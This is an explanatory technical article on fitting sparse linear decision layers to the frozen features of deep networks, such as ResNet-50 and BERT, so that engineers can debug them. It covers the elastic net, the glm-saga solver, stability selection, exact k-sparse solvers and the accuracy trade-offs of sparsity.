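# Sparse linear decision layers on deep features for debuggable classifiers

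## What a decision layer does and why to make it sparse

A sparse linear decision layer is the last layer of a neural-network classifier, fitted so that each class depends on only a few of the features that the rest of the network computes. The network learns these features from examples, and nobody chooses or names them in advance. This makes it hard for an engineer to tell why the network misclassified a photograph, or whether it gets right answers for bad reasons. A sparse last layer greatly reduces the number of features the engineer has to examine for a given class, although it does not explain the features themselves.

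### From features to a score

A deep classifier has two parts. The larger one, the feature extractor, turns an input into a long list of numbers. Each position in the list is a deep feature, and the number standing there for a particular input is the feature's activation. The decision layer, which engineers also call the head, then computes one score (a logit) for each class. For a single class the formula is a weighted sum:

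s = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ + b

The activations f₁ to fₙ are the same for all classes, but each class has its own weights w₁ to wₙ and its own constant b, called the bias. The network picks the class with the highest score.

A feature's contribution to a class's score is its weight multiplied by its activation. Suppose a class has weights 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3 on three features and a bias of zero, and a photograph produces activations of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The contributions are 1.6, 0.5 and −0.15, and the score is 1.95. Most of the score comes from the first feature, while the third counts slightly against the class. We could not have learned this from the weights alone, because a feature with a large weight adds nothing to the score when its activation is zero.

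The class with the highest score wins, so a score matters only relative to the others. If a rival class has the weights 0.2, 1.1 and 0 on the same features, its score for the same photograph is 0.4 + 1.1 + 0 = 1.5, and the first class wins by 0.45. Subtracting the rival's contributions from the winner's, feature by feature, splits that margin into 1.2, −0.6 and −0.15. The second feature raised the winner's score but raised the rival's by more, which a reader who looked only at the winner's contributions would miss.

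*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) explains single decisions by listing the features with the largest contributions (fur, face and ears for a rabbit). The contributions and the bias add up exactly to the score, but they explain only the decision layer. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, make the same reservation about part-prototype models, whose features measure how closely patches of an image resemble learned example parts. Such a model shows how the parts are linked to classes, but not how the network arrived at the parts.

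### Two million weights

The standard example is ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained on about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet collection. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* shows how the feature extractor connects to the decision layer. The extractor's last block produces 2,048 maps, each a coarse grid of values over the image, with negative values set to zero. The network averages each map into one number, and the decision layer, a single linear layer, turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 scores.

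That layer has 2,048 × 1,000 weights, a little over two million, and 1,000 biases. These make up only about 8% of the network's 25.6 million parameters, and the rest are in the feature extractor, but they are still too many for a person to read. Ordinary training produces a dense layer, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero, so every class score is a sum of some 2,048 terms. Looking at each feature for one minute would take 34 hours in total, and the reader would still not know how the terms combine for any one class.

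### Debugging as the goal

In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2021), Wong, Santurkar and Mądry proposed replacing the dense layer with a sparse one. They freeze a trained network's feature extractor and fit a new linear layer on its features, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. An engineer then uses existing visualization tools to examine the features that remain for a class, and looks at their weights. On ImageNet, this reduced the number of features per class from 2,048 to about 20, with a small loss of accuracy.

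Refitting is useful because a dense layer spreads information across so many features that its ten largest weights give a poor account of the whole. When Wong and colleagues restricted a dense ImageNet layer to its ten heaviest features, it lost a good part of its accuracy, and the remaining features did almost as well by themselves. In the sparse layer, the ten heaviest features carried nearly all the accuracy and the rest very little.

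The refitted network is a different classifier from the original. Its short list of features accounts exactly for its own scores, but the dense layer weights the same features differently, so a fault found in one may be weaker or absent in the other. An engineer who plans to keep the dense layer in service has to test it for the fault separately. Wong and colleagues did so for one comment classifier and found a milder form of the fault there too.

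They call model debugging an "intermediate goal" of interpretability, meaning that tools should help designers find unexpected behaviour, partly automatically, without fully explaining how the model decides. Most earlier methods attached meanings to single neurons or explained single decisions, and by 2021 several studies had argued that explanations of single decisions can mislead people about the model as a whole. Specialists had found most of the known faults through long investigations. One investigation found that skin-lesion detectors used visual artefacts in the images, and another that comment filters treated the mention of an identity group as a sign of toxicity.

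A debugging tool is also easier to evaluate than an explanation. It succeeds if it points to a suspicious feature and a designer can then confirm the fault by experiment, for example by altering an input and watching the score. It can miss other faults and still be useful, whereas an explanation of the whole model would have to account for them.

Many of the faults designers hope to catch are spurious correlations, patterns that accompany a class in the training data but are not part of what defines it. For example, snorkels appear in photographs with water. If a feature that responds to water has a positive weight for "snorkel", any picture of water gets a higher snorkel score, even if it contains no snorkel. Test photographs from the same source may never expose the fault, because water and snorkels appear together there too.

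In their work on images, Wong and colleagues used a narrower test. They counted a pattern as spurious if it belonged to the object's surroundings, so for a car, a road would be spurious but a wheel would not. They chose this test because people can check it easily, but it misses accidental regularities on the object itself, such as a colour that happened to be common among the training examples. Text has no comparable surroundings, so deciding whether the mention of a religion in a comment is spurious requires a judgement about meaning. A road is also often fair evidence for a car, so a "spurious" label is a reason to investigate the model rather than proof that it is wrong.

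### Three counts behind the word "sparse"

When researchers report how sparse a model is, they may be counting any of three things, and the numbers can differ a great deal.

Features per class is the number of non-zero weights in the decision layer divided by the number of classes. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) define it this way in *Take 5* and aim for five. *VLG-CBM* (2024) has a closely related measure, the "number of effective concepts", which is the average number of concepts a model uses to predict a class. Both measures are averages, so some classes can use many more features or concepts than the average.

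The total number of features a layer uses, counting every feature with a non-zero weight for at least one class, is separate from the number it uses per class. A layer with five features per class on ImageNet has 5,000 non-zero weights, which can be spread over as many as 2,048 features or far fewer. Norrenbrock and colleagues built one model that could use all 2,048 and another with only 50. In the 50-feature model, each feature serves 100 classes on average; if the other model used every feature, each would serve two or three. Both models have equally short feature lists for each class, but a person who wants to understand the whole model has to study 50 features in one and as many as 2,048 in the other. *DINO-QPM* (2026) distinguishes the two properties by calling a layer with few features per class and few in total both "sparse" and "low-dimensional".

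A model with few features in total can still use many of them for each class. Norrenbrock and colleagues compared their method with a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then computes the class from them. On photographs of 200 bird species, the bottleneck model had 112 concepts, and its decision layer used all of them for every class. *VLG-CBM* objects to dense layers like this because each decision involves the whole set of concepts.

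The number of features active for one image is usually even smaller, because a non-zero weight contributes nothing when the activation is zero. For example, *PIPNet3D* (2024), a part-prototype model that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, began training with 512 prototypes and ended with an average of 7.0 across five versions of the model. The explanation of a single scan contained an average of 3.8 of them.

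This last count depends on the cut-off. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) counts a prototype as present in an image when its normalized similarity score exceeds 0.1. A threshold is also necessary for a ResNet-50 because each of its features is an average over the image, so even a faint response in one corner makes the value non-zero.

Standardizing features means that a feature missing from the image still contributes to the decision. Wong and colleagues standardize each feature before fitting, so that its mean over the training data is zero. An activation of zero then means "about average", and a missing feature has a negative value. If its weight is positive, its absence counts as evidence against the class. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) also standardize features. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, they propose a "number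 of contributing concepts", which extends the measure in *VLG-CBM* to individual decisions.

### What has to hold for the method to work

Norrenbrock and colleagues say in *Take 5* that a person can understand a decision only if it uses very few features and those features are interpretable. Wong and colleagues also depend on both conditions, but they count a larger number of features as "few".

We can test whether a few features are enough by fitting the layer and measuring its accuracy. Fifty features taken five at a time give more than two million distinct sets, which is ample for 1,000 classes, but the features a network has learned may not fall into sets that separate the classes.

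It is less clear how few features a person needs. The target of five comes from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing, which Norrenbrock and colleagues cite for the claim that people can handle seven aspects at once, give or take two. This seems a weak basis for a threshold, because Miller studied how many items people can hold in mind or tell apart, whereas an engineer debugging a classifier can go through a list on a screen item by item. The ImageNet layer of Wong and colleagues uses about 20 features per class, which is well above Miller's limit but need not be a defect for debugging.

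The other condition, that each feature be understandable, is separate from sparsity, and a layer can meet either without the other. Nauta and Seifert's twelve properties of a good explanation include both "compactness", which is the size of the explanation, and "covariate complexity", which is how complex its features are.

*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) gives direct evidence of this. It studies a classifier whose decision layer is about as simple as possible, with at most five features per class and every weight either one or zero. The researchers trained it on a mixture of bird and car photographs, which should have almost no visual parts in common, yet individual features responded to both certain birds and certain cars. All five features for the western gull were polysemantic, meaning that each responded to several unrelated things. Mixing birds and cars makes such features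 more likely, but the paper also reports signs of them on ImageNet and other ordinary datasets, using a less direct measure.

The two conditions may even conflict. Cutting the total number of features leaves a person fewer to study but makes each one serve more classes. The hope behind *Take 5* and its successors is that a feature shared by many classes will have to stand for something general, such as a colour or the shape of a wing. But a network can also share a feature among unrelated classes, as the features that join birds to cars show. With 50 features for 1,000 classes, each feature serves 100 classes on average, and nothing guarantees that those 100 share any one visible property.

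## Fitting a sparse layer with the elastic net

To make the decision layer sparse, Wong and colleagues fit a new layer with the elastic net, a penalty on the weights that Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie published in 2005. They chose this over the simplest method, deleting the dense layer's smallest weights as engineers do to compress networks, because statisticians have studied sparse linear models for decades and have methods with proven guarantees. They also wrote a solver, glm-saga, that can fit the elastic net on all of ImageNet.

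### The objective

Fitting starts with a single pass of the training images through the frozen extractor. The feature vectors stay the same from then on, so the solver never has to run the network again. It looks for the weights and biases that make this sum as small as possible:

average cross-entropy + λ · [ α Σ|w| + ½(1 − α) Σw² ]

Cross-entropy measures how badly the layer fits the training data. The softmax function first turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each class's score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The cross-entropy for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of its correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

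The part in brackets is the elastic net. Its sums run over every weight of every class, and the biases are not penalized. The first sum, of absolute values, is the L1 penalty, and the second, of squares, is the L2 penalty. The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and α sets the mix of L1 and L2. With α = 1 the method is the lasso, and with α = 0 it is ridge regression. In their timing tests, Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99, which is almost pure L1. They present the elastic net for regression, with squared error as the first term of the objective, and Norrenbrock and colleagues write out the version with cross-entropy.

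### Why some weights become exactly zero

For a positive weight w, the L1 part of the penalty grows at a constant rate of λα, however small w is. The L2 part grows at a rate of λ(1 − α)w, which approaches zero as w does. An L2 penalty alone therefore leaves most weights small but non-zero, because reducing a small weight to exactly zero barely lowers the penalty.

With an L1 penalty, a weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it would reduce the cross-entropy at a rate above λα. If λα is 0.01, a feature that would reduce the cross-entropy at a rate of 0.008 gets no weight. A feature that would reduce it at a rate of 0.02 gets a weight, which grows until the rate falls to about the level of the penalty.

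The L2 penalty makes the solution unique. Wong and colleagues also say it improves accuracy and produces a grouping effect, in which strongly correlated features receive non-zero weights together.

Standardizing the features keeps the penalty from depending on their scale. Suppose two features carry the same information but one has a tenth of the spread of the other. It needs a weight ten times as large to contribute as much to the score, so its L1 penalty is also ten times as large. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes this difference. An engineer can later convert the layer to work on the original feature scale by dividing each weight by the feature's standard deviation and adjusting the biases. Weights that are zero stay zero.

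### One round of glm-saga

The solver gets its name from generalized linear models, the family that includes this classifier, and from SAGA, an algorithm that Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien published in 2014. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw a small batch of training images (512 in the timing tests). For each image and class, compute the error, which is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class and minus 0 for any other.
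2. Multiply the errors by the images' features and average over the batch. The result is the new gradient g. Do the same with the errors stored when these images last came up, which gives the old gradient g′.
3. Change the weights by −γ(g − g′ + ḡ), where γ is the learning rate and ḡ is the average of the stored gradients over the whole training set. Change the biases in the same way.
4. Shrink every weight towards zero with the proximal step.
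5. Replace the stored errors of these images with the new ones, and update ḡ.

Subtracting the old gradient cancels noise. If a batch contains many birds, g is skewed towards birds, but g′ comes from the same images and has much the same skew. Subtracting g′ removes most of the skew, and adding ḡ restores the direction for the training set as a whole. As the weights settle, the errors change less between visits, g and g′ become nearly equal, and the noise shrinks towards zero, so the solver can keep a fixed learning rate. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent has to lower its learning rate gradually to zero for the weights to converge, because its noise persists.

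### The proximal step

The proximal step applies the penalty. It replaces each weight w with the value v that minimizes ½(v − w)² + λ₁|v| + ½λ₂v², a compromise between staying close to w and paying less penalty. The two constants are λ₁ = γλα and λ₂ = γλ(1 − α). For a positive v, setting the derivative to zero gives v − w + λ₁ + λ₂v = 0, and solving for v gives the first line of the rule:

- if w > λ₁, the new weight is (w − λ₁) / (1 + λ₂)
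- if w < −λ₁, the new weight is (w + λ₁) / (1 + λ₂)
- otherwise, the new weight is 0

The formula printed in the paper by Wong and colleagues is missing the minus sign in its second condition. Code written from it would produce almost no zeros, because every weight below λ₁ would meet that condition.

With λ₁ = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.01, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.25/1.01, or about 0.248. A weight of 0.04 lies within the threshold and becomes 0. A weight of −0.12 becomes −0.07/1.01, or about −0.069. The L1 penalty causes nearly all of the shrinkage, and its share would be larger still at α = 0.99, because a λ₁ of 0.05 would go with a λ₂ of only about 0.0005.

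The rule also shrinks the weights that it keeps. The next gradient step pushes the useful ones back up, but they settle at smaller values than they would in a layer fitted to the same features without the elastic net penalty.

### Storing errors instead of gradients

SAGA needs the last gradient for every training image, and each gradient has one entry per weight in the layer. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that is 2,048 × 1,000 numbers per image, or about 8 megabytes at four bytes each. All 1.28 million images require about 10 terabytes.

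Defazio and colleagues had already shown how to avoid this for linear models. The gradient for one image is the product of its 1,000 errors and its 2,048 features. The features never change, so the solver can store only the errors and recompute the gradient when needed. This takes one number per image and class, or about 5 gigabytes for ImageNet, compared with about 10 gigabytes for the features.

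The gradient of the L2 penalty depends on the weights at the time, so a list of errors is not enough to rebuild it. To keep the saving, Wong and colleagues moved the L2 penalty out of the gradient and into the proximal step. The part of the objective that remains in the gradient may then lack the strong convexity that the published proof of fast convergence requires. They acknowledge this and report that the solver converges well in practice with little tuning.

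### The regularization path

Nobody knows in advance which λ gives a suitable number of features, so glm-saga fits a whole series of layers, the regularization path. It begins at the smallest penalty for which all weights are zero and only the biases remain:

λ_max = max |(1/N) Σ xy| / α

Here x is a standardized feature, y is the target, and the sum runs over the N training images. For classification, y is 1 for images of a given class and 0 for all others, and the maximum runs over all feature-class pairs. The solver then lowers the penalty in equal steps on a logarithmic scale until it reaches a thousandth of λ_max. With 100 values, each is about 7% below the one before. Each fit starts from the previous solution (a "warm start"), which is usually close to the new one.

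Wong and colleagues took this scheme from glmnet, a widely used statistics package. *Penalized negative binomial models for modeling an overdispersed count outcome* contrasts glmnet with an older package, glmpath, which estimates the next penalty at which the set of non-zero weights will change. A fixed grid is simpler, but if several features enter the model between two neighbouring penalties, the path does not show which came first.

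The formula for λ_max also shows which features have an advantage. For one class, the sum equals the class's share of the training images times the average standardized activation on those images. If features are either on or off, one that is on for a single class out of 1,000 has a standardized value of about 32 when it is on, while one that is on for 100 classes has a value of 3. Considered alone, the first would enter the path at a penalty ten times as high. The first feature is a class detector, meaning it stands for one class, so naming it does not explain how the network recognizes that class. Real features are graded, which should weaken the effect, but nothing in the objective favours a general feature over a class detector.

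Glm-saga has two stopping rules. The first stops the solver when the weights and biases together change by no more than 0.0001 in Euclidean distance from one step to the next. Wong and colleagues found that the number of non-zero weights has usually stopped changing by then. On ImageNet, where batches vary too much for this rule, they stop when the training loss has not improved by more than 0.0001 for more than five passes through the data. Because the second rule tracks the loss rather than which features are selected, a feature with a very small weight might still have dropped out or come in if the solver had run longer.

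### Running time

Wong and colleagues compared glm-saga with glmnet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each solver computed a path of 100 layers.

| Training images | glmnet (minutes) | glm-saga (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 39 | 19 |
| 5,000 | 58 | 22 |
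| 50,000 | 776 | 33 |

Glmnet is faster than glm-saga on the two smallest problems, because gradient methods take some time to converge even on little data. On all 50,000 images, glmnet takes nearly 13 hours and glm-saga takes 33 minutes. Glm-saga computed the full ImageNet path in about 6 hours.

Glmnet ran on a six-core processor and glm-saga on a graphics card, so the comparison mixes a difference in algorithm with a difference in hardware. The two are hard to separate because glmnet uses coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed, leaving little for a graphics card to do in parallel. The growth in running time is more informative than the ratio of the two solvers' times. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 images multiplied glmnet's time by 13 and glm-saga's by 1.5. The graphics card was only 10–20% busy, so these problems were too small to show its full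 speed.

General-purpose libraries such as PyTorch are no substitute, because their usual optimizers work badly with the L1 penalty, which is not differentiable at zero. Wong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fitting the same CIFAR-10 problem took about four hours for a single value of λ.

### Choosing one layer from the path

To choose among the 100 layers, Wong and colleagues set aside 10% of the training images and measure each layer's accuracy on them. They then pick the sparsest layer whose accuracy is within 5% of the best. They describe this threshold as illustrative, and engineers can change it to suit their needs.

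The number of features per class therefore depends partly on this rule. The rule gave about 20 features per class for a standard ResNet-50 and about 39 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 (one trained on deliberately distorted images). Researchers can also fix the number of features per class and accept the resulting accuracy. When Norrenbrock and colleagues used glm-saga as a baseline, they took from the path the layer that had at most five features per class.

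The most accurate layer can include features that have no real connection with the label. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) tested the lasso on data about vitamin production in 115 samples of bacteria, with the activity of 4,088 genes as features. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real connection between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. With the penalty that predicted best in cross-validation, the lasso still selected 14 of the shuffled genes. Accepting slightly lower accuracy should remove many such features, though it can also remove weak but genuine ones.

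Neither rule limits the total number of features in the layer, because the elastic net penalizes each weight separately and different classes can use different features. To limit the total, glm-saga has a group version that treats a feature's weights as one vector and compares the vector's length with the threshold. With the constants used above, weights of 0.3 and 0.4 for two classes form a vector of length 0.5, and both shrink by about 11%. Weights of 0.03 and 0.02 form a vector of length 0.036, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so both become zero. Norrenbrock and colleagues adapted this version to add one feature at a time and used it to pick 50 of 2,048 features.

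Wong and colleagues suggest also using the order in which features enter the path to rank their importance, even for the original dense layer, since features that enter early should matter more for accuracy. In their examples, the early features also looked more closely related to the class. The ranking is unreliable when features overlap.

### When features are interchangeable

Suppose two features are identical and a class needs a total weight of 0.4 on them. The layer can give 0.4 to one and nothing to the other, 0.2 to each, or split the weight between them in any other way. Every split produces the same scores. The L1 penalty is also the same, because the absolute values always add up to 0.4, so with L1 alone the choice of split is arbitrary.

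The L2 penalty breaks the tie in favor of splitting the weight, since 0.2² + 0.2² is half of 0.4². At α = 0.99, however, the total penalty differs by only 0.1%. Leaving out the common factor λ, it is 0.3968 when one feature has all the weight and 0.3964 when each has half.

Two deep features are rarely identical, and a slight difference between them can outweigh the L2 term. In the fitted layer, the covariance of a feature with the remaining errors has to balance the penalty on its weight. For the pair above, one feature gets the entire weight of 0.4 if its covariance with the errors is 0.4% greater than the other's. A different sample of training images could easily reverse a difference of that size. With so little L2 in the mixture, the grouping effect that Wong and colleagues describe is too weak to guarantee that both features appear on the list.

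*Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* gives the usual summary of the two extremes: ridge regression draws the weights of correlated features together, whereas the lasso picks one feature and ignores the rest. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for the lasso. In their model, the outcome depends on a strong hidden variable, observed only through two noisy copies, and a weaker visible variable. With enough data and little noise, the lasso first selects one of the copies, each with equal probability. It then selects the weaker variable before the second copy, although the second copy would have predicted the outcome almost as well as the first.

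The order in which features enter the model is a poor guide to their importance, because a feature can enter late, or never, if a near-copy of it is already there. Deep networks seem to have many such overlapping features. In the dense ImageNet layer of Wong and colleagues, accuracy was 74% with all the features, 58% with only the ten features with the largest weights, and 55% with only the others.

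An engineer debugging the classifier can learn about the refitted layer from the features on the list, but can infer little about the network from a feature's absence. Suppose two features respond to water and only one has a nonzero weight for "snorkel". If the engineer deletes that feature and refits the layer, the other may take its place.

### Stability selection

Refitting the layer on different samples would show how arbitrary the list of selected features is, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann turned this idea into a method. They run the lasso on about 100 random halves of the training data and keep the features selected in more than a set fraction of the runs. Fractions between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results.

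Under certain assumptions, the method limits the expected number of falsely selected features:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of features available, q the average number selected in one run, and π the cut-off. For one class of a ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, 20 of them selected per run and a cut-off of 0.9, the bound is 400/(0.8 × 2,048), or about 0.24 false features. Over 1,000 classes, it would still allow about 240.

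Deep features probably do not meet the proof's assumptions. The proof requires all irrelevant features to be statistically interchangeable, but a network's features overlap unevenly. It also assumes that there is a single true set of relevant features. Such a set may exist for genes, but a network that spreads the same information over many features does not have one.

In the experiment with shuffled genes, three of the six real genes stood out on the ordinary lasso path, and at least four stood out by selection frequency. All six ranked ahead of the shuffled genes when Meinshausen and Bühlmann also used the randomized lasso, which varies the penalty on each gene at random from run to run.

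Overlapping features are also a problem for stability selection, because the lasso's selections are divided among them. If ten features are near-copies of one another and the lasso picks one at random each time, each has a selection frequency of about 0.1 and all ten fall below the cut-off. Faletto and Bien simulated ten near-copies of a strong signal, ten weaker signals and 80 noise features. The copies were selected less often than many of the weak signals, and for most numbers of selected features, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone.

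Their remedy is to group correlated features first and count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a group. A weighted average of the group then serves as one feature. This restores the missing signal, but someone has to decide how similar two features must be to share a group. In a decision layer, a person would also have to interpret the average, which could be harder to describe than any of its members.

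*On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) uses resampling to choose the penalty λ. It measures how well the selected sets agree across samples and looks for the λ that gives high agreement with the least loss of accuracy. This would be a useful addition to the 5% rule, which is based on accuracy and list length but not on whether the list would stay the same on other data.

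Running time is the main obstacle at ImageNet scale. If it is proportional to the number of images, 100 fits on half the data take as long as 50 fits on all of it. At 6 hours per path on the full data, that is about 12 days on one graphics card.

### Limiting the number of weights directly

The L1 penalty is a stand-in for the limit the engineer wants on the number of non-zero weights. Imposing that limit directly makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose just 10 features out of 2,048. Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026), in *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, argue that the effort can be worthwhile because the lasso may give poor solutions when features are numerous or strongly correlated. They minimize the loss plus an L2 penalty, allowing at most k non-zero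 weights and limiting each weight's size.

Their solver uses branch and bound. It repeatedly splits the problem by forcing a feature in or out, producing a tree of smaller problems. It computes a lower bound on the loss for each branch and discards the branch if the bound is no better than the best solution found so far. When no branches remain, that solution is provably optimal. Liu and colleagues made the bounds fast to compute on a graphics card. Liu and Lodi (2026) later processed many branches at once in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*.

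The two sets of experiments also show how much feature correlation affects the search. Both include a simulated binary classification problem with 1,000 features, 1,000 examples and a limit of 10 non-zero weights. The solver of Liu and colleagues examined 1,121 branches at a feature correlation of 0.5, and the newer solver examined 742,719 at a correlation of 0.9. The ratio is only a rough guide because the search procedures differ, but it is consistent with there being many feature sets that predict almost equally well. The newer solver still finished in under eight minutes, while its predecessor reached the three-hour limit far from proving its solution optimal.

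These problems are much smaller than an ImageNet decision layer. The closest in width has 2,000 features, 2,000 examples and one output, and took 161 seconds to solve. Solving a thousand such problems, one for each ImageNet class, would take about 45 hours, even before accounting for ImageNet having 640 times as many examples. Treating the classes separately would also change the objective, since the softmax ties their scores together. For now, exact solvers look practical for classifiers with few classes, such as a toxic comment detector.

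To work at larger scale, other researchers have given up either the proof or the elastic net. *QPM* (2025) uses quadratic programming to assign the same number of features to every class, then retrains the features to fit that assignment. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) replaces the elastic-net layer with a Bayesian one and reports better accuracy overall than Wong and colleagues at equal sparsity. However, its results come from fine-tuning the original model, so the gain may not be due to the new layer alone.

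An optimal list of features can be as arbitrary as one chosen by the lasso if thousands of others are nearly as good. Liu and Lodi's solver can keep every list whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the best, a collection statisticians call a Rashomon set. To do this, it discards a branch only when the branch's bound exceeds that limit. If the collection would be too large, the solver keeps a fixed number of the best lists. An engineer could then see which features appear in all the good lists and which have substitutes. Features with substitutes may be missing from any one sparse layer by chance.

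## What sparsity costs when the features are frozen

On ImageNet, a sparse layer with about 20 features per class loses less than two percentage points of accuracy. The drop varies considerably between tasks, and it rises steeply when each class can use only five features.

### Dense and sparse accuracy

Wong and colleagues measured the loss on images and text, choosing each sparse layer by their 5% rule. For images, they used ImageNet and Places-10, which has photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bridges and hotel rooms. Their text classifiers are built on BERT, a language network that passes 768 features to its decision layer. One sorts sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) into positive and negative.

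| Classifier | Dense (%) | Sparse (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 74.03 | 72.24 | −1.79 |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet | 77.07 | 73.48 | −3.59 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 61.23 | 59.99 | −1.24 |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.30 | 77.40 | −5.90 |
| Places-10, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 80.20 | 77.80 | −2.40 |
| SST sentiment, BERT | 91.51 | 90.37 | −1.14 |

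The paper's appendix gives different values for two of these figures. It lists 90.71% for the sparse SST layer and 57.65% for the adversarially trained ImageNet layer with about 39 features per class, which Wong and colleagues used in their studies with people.

Places-10 has only ten classes, yet its standard network lost more accuracy than any ImageNet network. This may be because the selection rule allows sparser layers until accuracy has fallen by 5%, so an easy task can end with very few features instead of a small loss.

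The 5% limit applies only to the validation images. An extractor trained on the whole training set was also trained on these images, so the loss on new images can be larger or smaller than 5%.

The toxicity classifiers come from two BERT models. Toxic-BERT is an ordinary classifier of Wikipedia comments, while Debiased-BERT is meant to avoid treating mentions of identity groups as toxic. Wong and colleagues balanced the test set for each label so that half the comments carry it, so guessing scores 50%.

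| Label | Toxic-BERT, dense (%) | Toxic-BERT, sparse (%) | Debiased-BERT, dense (%) | Debiased-BERT, sparse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 83.33 | 82.47 | 91.61 | 87.59 |
| Severely toxic | 71.53 | 67.57 | 63.08 | 55.86 |
| Obscene | 80.41 | 77.32 | 85.36 | 81.50 |
| Threat | 77.01 | 76.30 | 77.49 | 68.96 |
| Insult | 72.72 | 77.14 | 85.63 | 79.28 |
| Identity hate | 79.85 | 74.93 | 76.12 | 71.98 |

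Of the twelve toxicity classifiers in this table, only Toxic-BERT's insult classifier improved with a sparse layer, although Wong and colleagues write that toxicity classifiers with fewer than ten features per class generalize better than dense ones. The other eleven lost between 0.7 and 8.5 points, and Debiased-BERT lost 5.7 points on average. Some of these losses are large relative to the dense classifier's margin over guessing. On severe toxicity, Debiased-BERT's margin fell from 13.1 points with the dense layer to 5.9 with the sparse one.

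The sparse layer's gain on insults may come from a changed threshold rather than better features. Refitting also changes the bias, which moves the threshold above which a comment counts as an insult. Most comments in the original data are harmless, and a threshold that suits that data can miss many insults in a balanced test. Lowering it could raise accuracy by several points even if the layer ranked the comments no better than before.

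### Five features per class

Norrenbrock and colleagues tested glm-saga at their much stricter limit of five features per class. With the extractor frozen, the sparse layer reached 58.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for the dense layer. On CUB-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the sparse layer reached 78.0%, compared with 86.6% for the dense layer.

Some of this loss probably comes from the L1 penalty. Reaching five features per class requires a high penalty, which also shrinks the remaining weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues improved the layer by starting with a lower penalty, which left up to ten features per class, and then deleting the smallest weights until an average of five remained. On ImageNet, this scored 62.2% with the same frozen features, a gain of 4.2 points. Deleting small weights, the simple method that Wong and colleagues passed over, therefore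 seems useful as a last step after the elastic net.

The next table gives results for layers trimmed this way, all on ResNet-50 features. In the last column, the whole layer can use only 50 different features.

| Dataset | Classes | Dense (%) | Five features per class (%) | Five per class, 50 in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 100 | 90.0 | 88.4 | 87.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 93.2 | 90.9 | 89.3 |
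| CUB-2011 | 200 | 86.6 | 81.8 | 79.5 |
| NABirds | 555 | 84.2 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 76.1 | 62.2 | 44.8 |

ImageNet has the most classes and loses the most accuracy, but it also differs in how the extractor was trained. For each of the four smaller datasets, Norrenbrock and colleagues first trained the extractor on that dataset, whereas for ImageNet they used a pretrained network unchanged. Limiting the total to 50 features lowered accuracy by another one to two and a half points on the smaller datasets and 17 points on ImageNet. Retraining the extractor afterward to suit the sparse layer recovers most of the accuracy lost on ImageNet.

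The accuracy lost to sparsity also depends on the type of network. With dense layers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, another standard image network, reach 86.6% and 86.3% accuracy on CUB-2011. With five features per class, ResNet-50 fell to 84.0% and DenseNet-121 to 76.2%. (Both five-feature results come from extractors trained with an extra loss that makes features respond to different parts of the image.) An engineer therefore can't predict how much accuracy sparsity will lose from the accuracy of the dense layer.

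### Keeping only the largest weights

An engineer could skip the refitting and read only the largest weights of the dense layer. Lenders do something similar when they tell applicants the main reasons for a decision. To find out how much this leaves out, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with only the k largest weights for each class, then with only those weights removed. They used k = 10 for images and k = 5 for text.

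| Classifier | Dense, top k (%) | Dense, rest (%) | Sparse, top k (%) | Sparse, rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, wider ResNet | 72.42 | 48.75 | 73.45 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 28.99 | 34.65 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Places-10, ResNet-50 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| SST sentiment | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

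Someone who studied only the ten features with the largest weights in the dense ImageNet layer could easily miss a fault that depends on the other 2,038. In the sparse layer, the top ten account for most of what the layer does.

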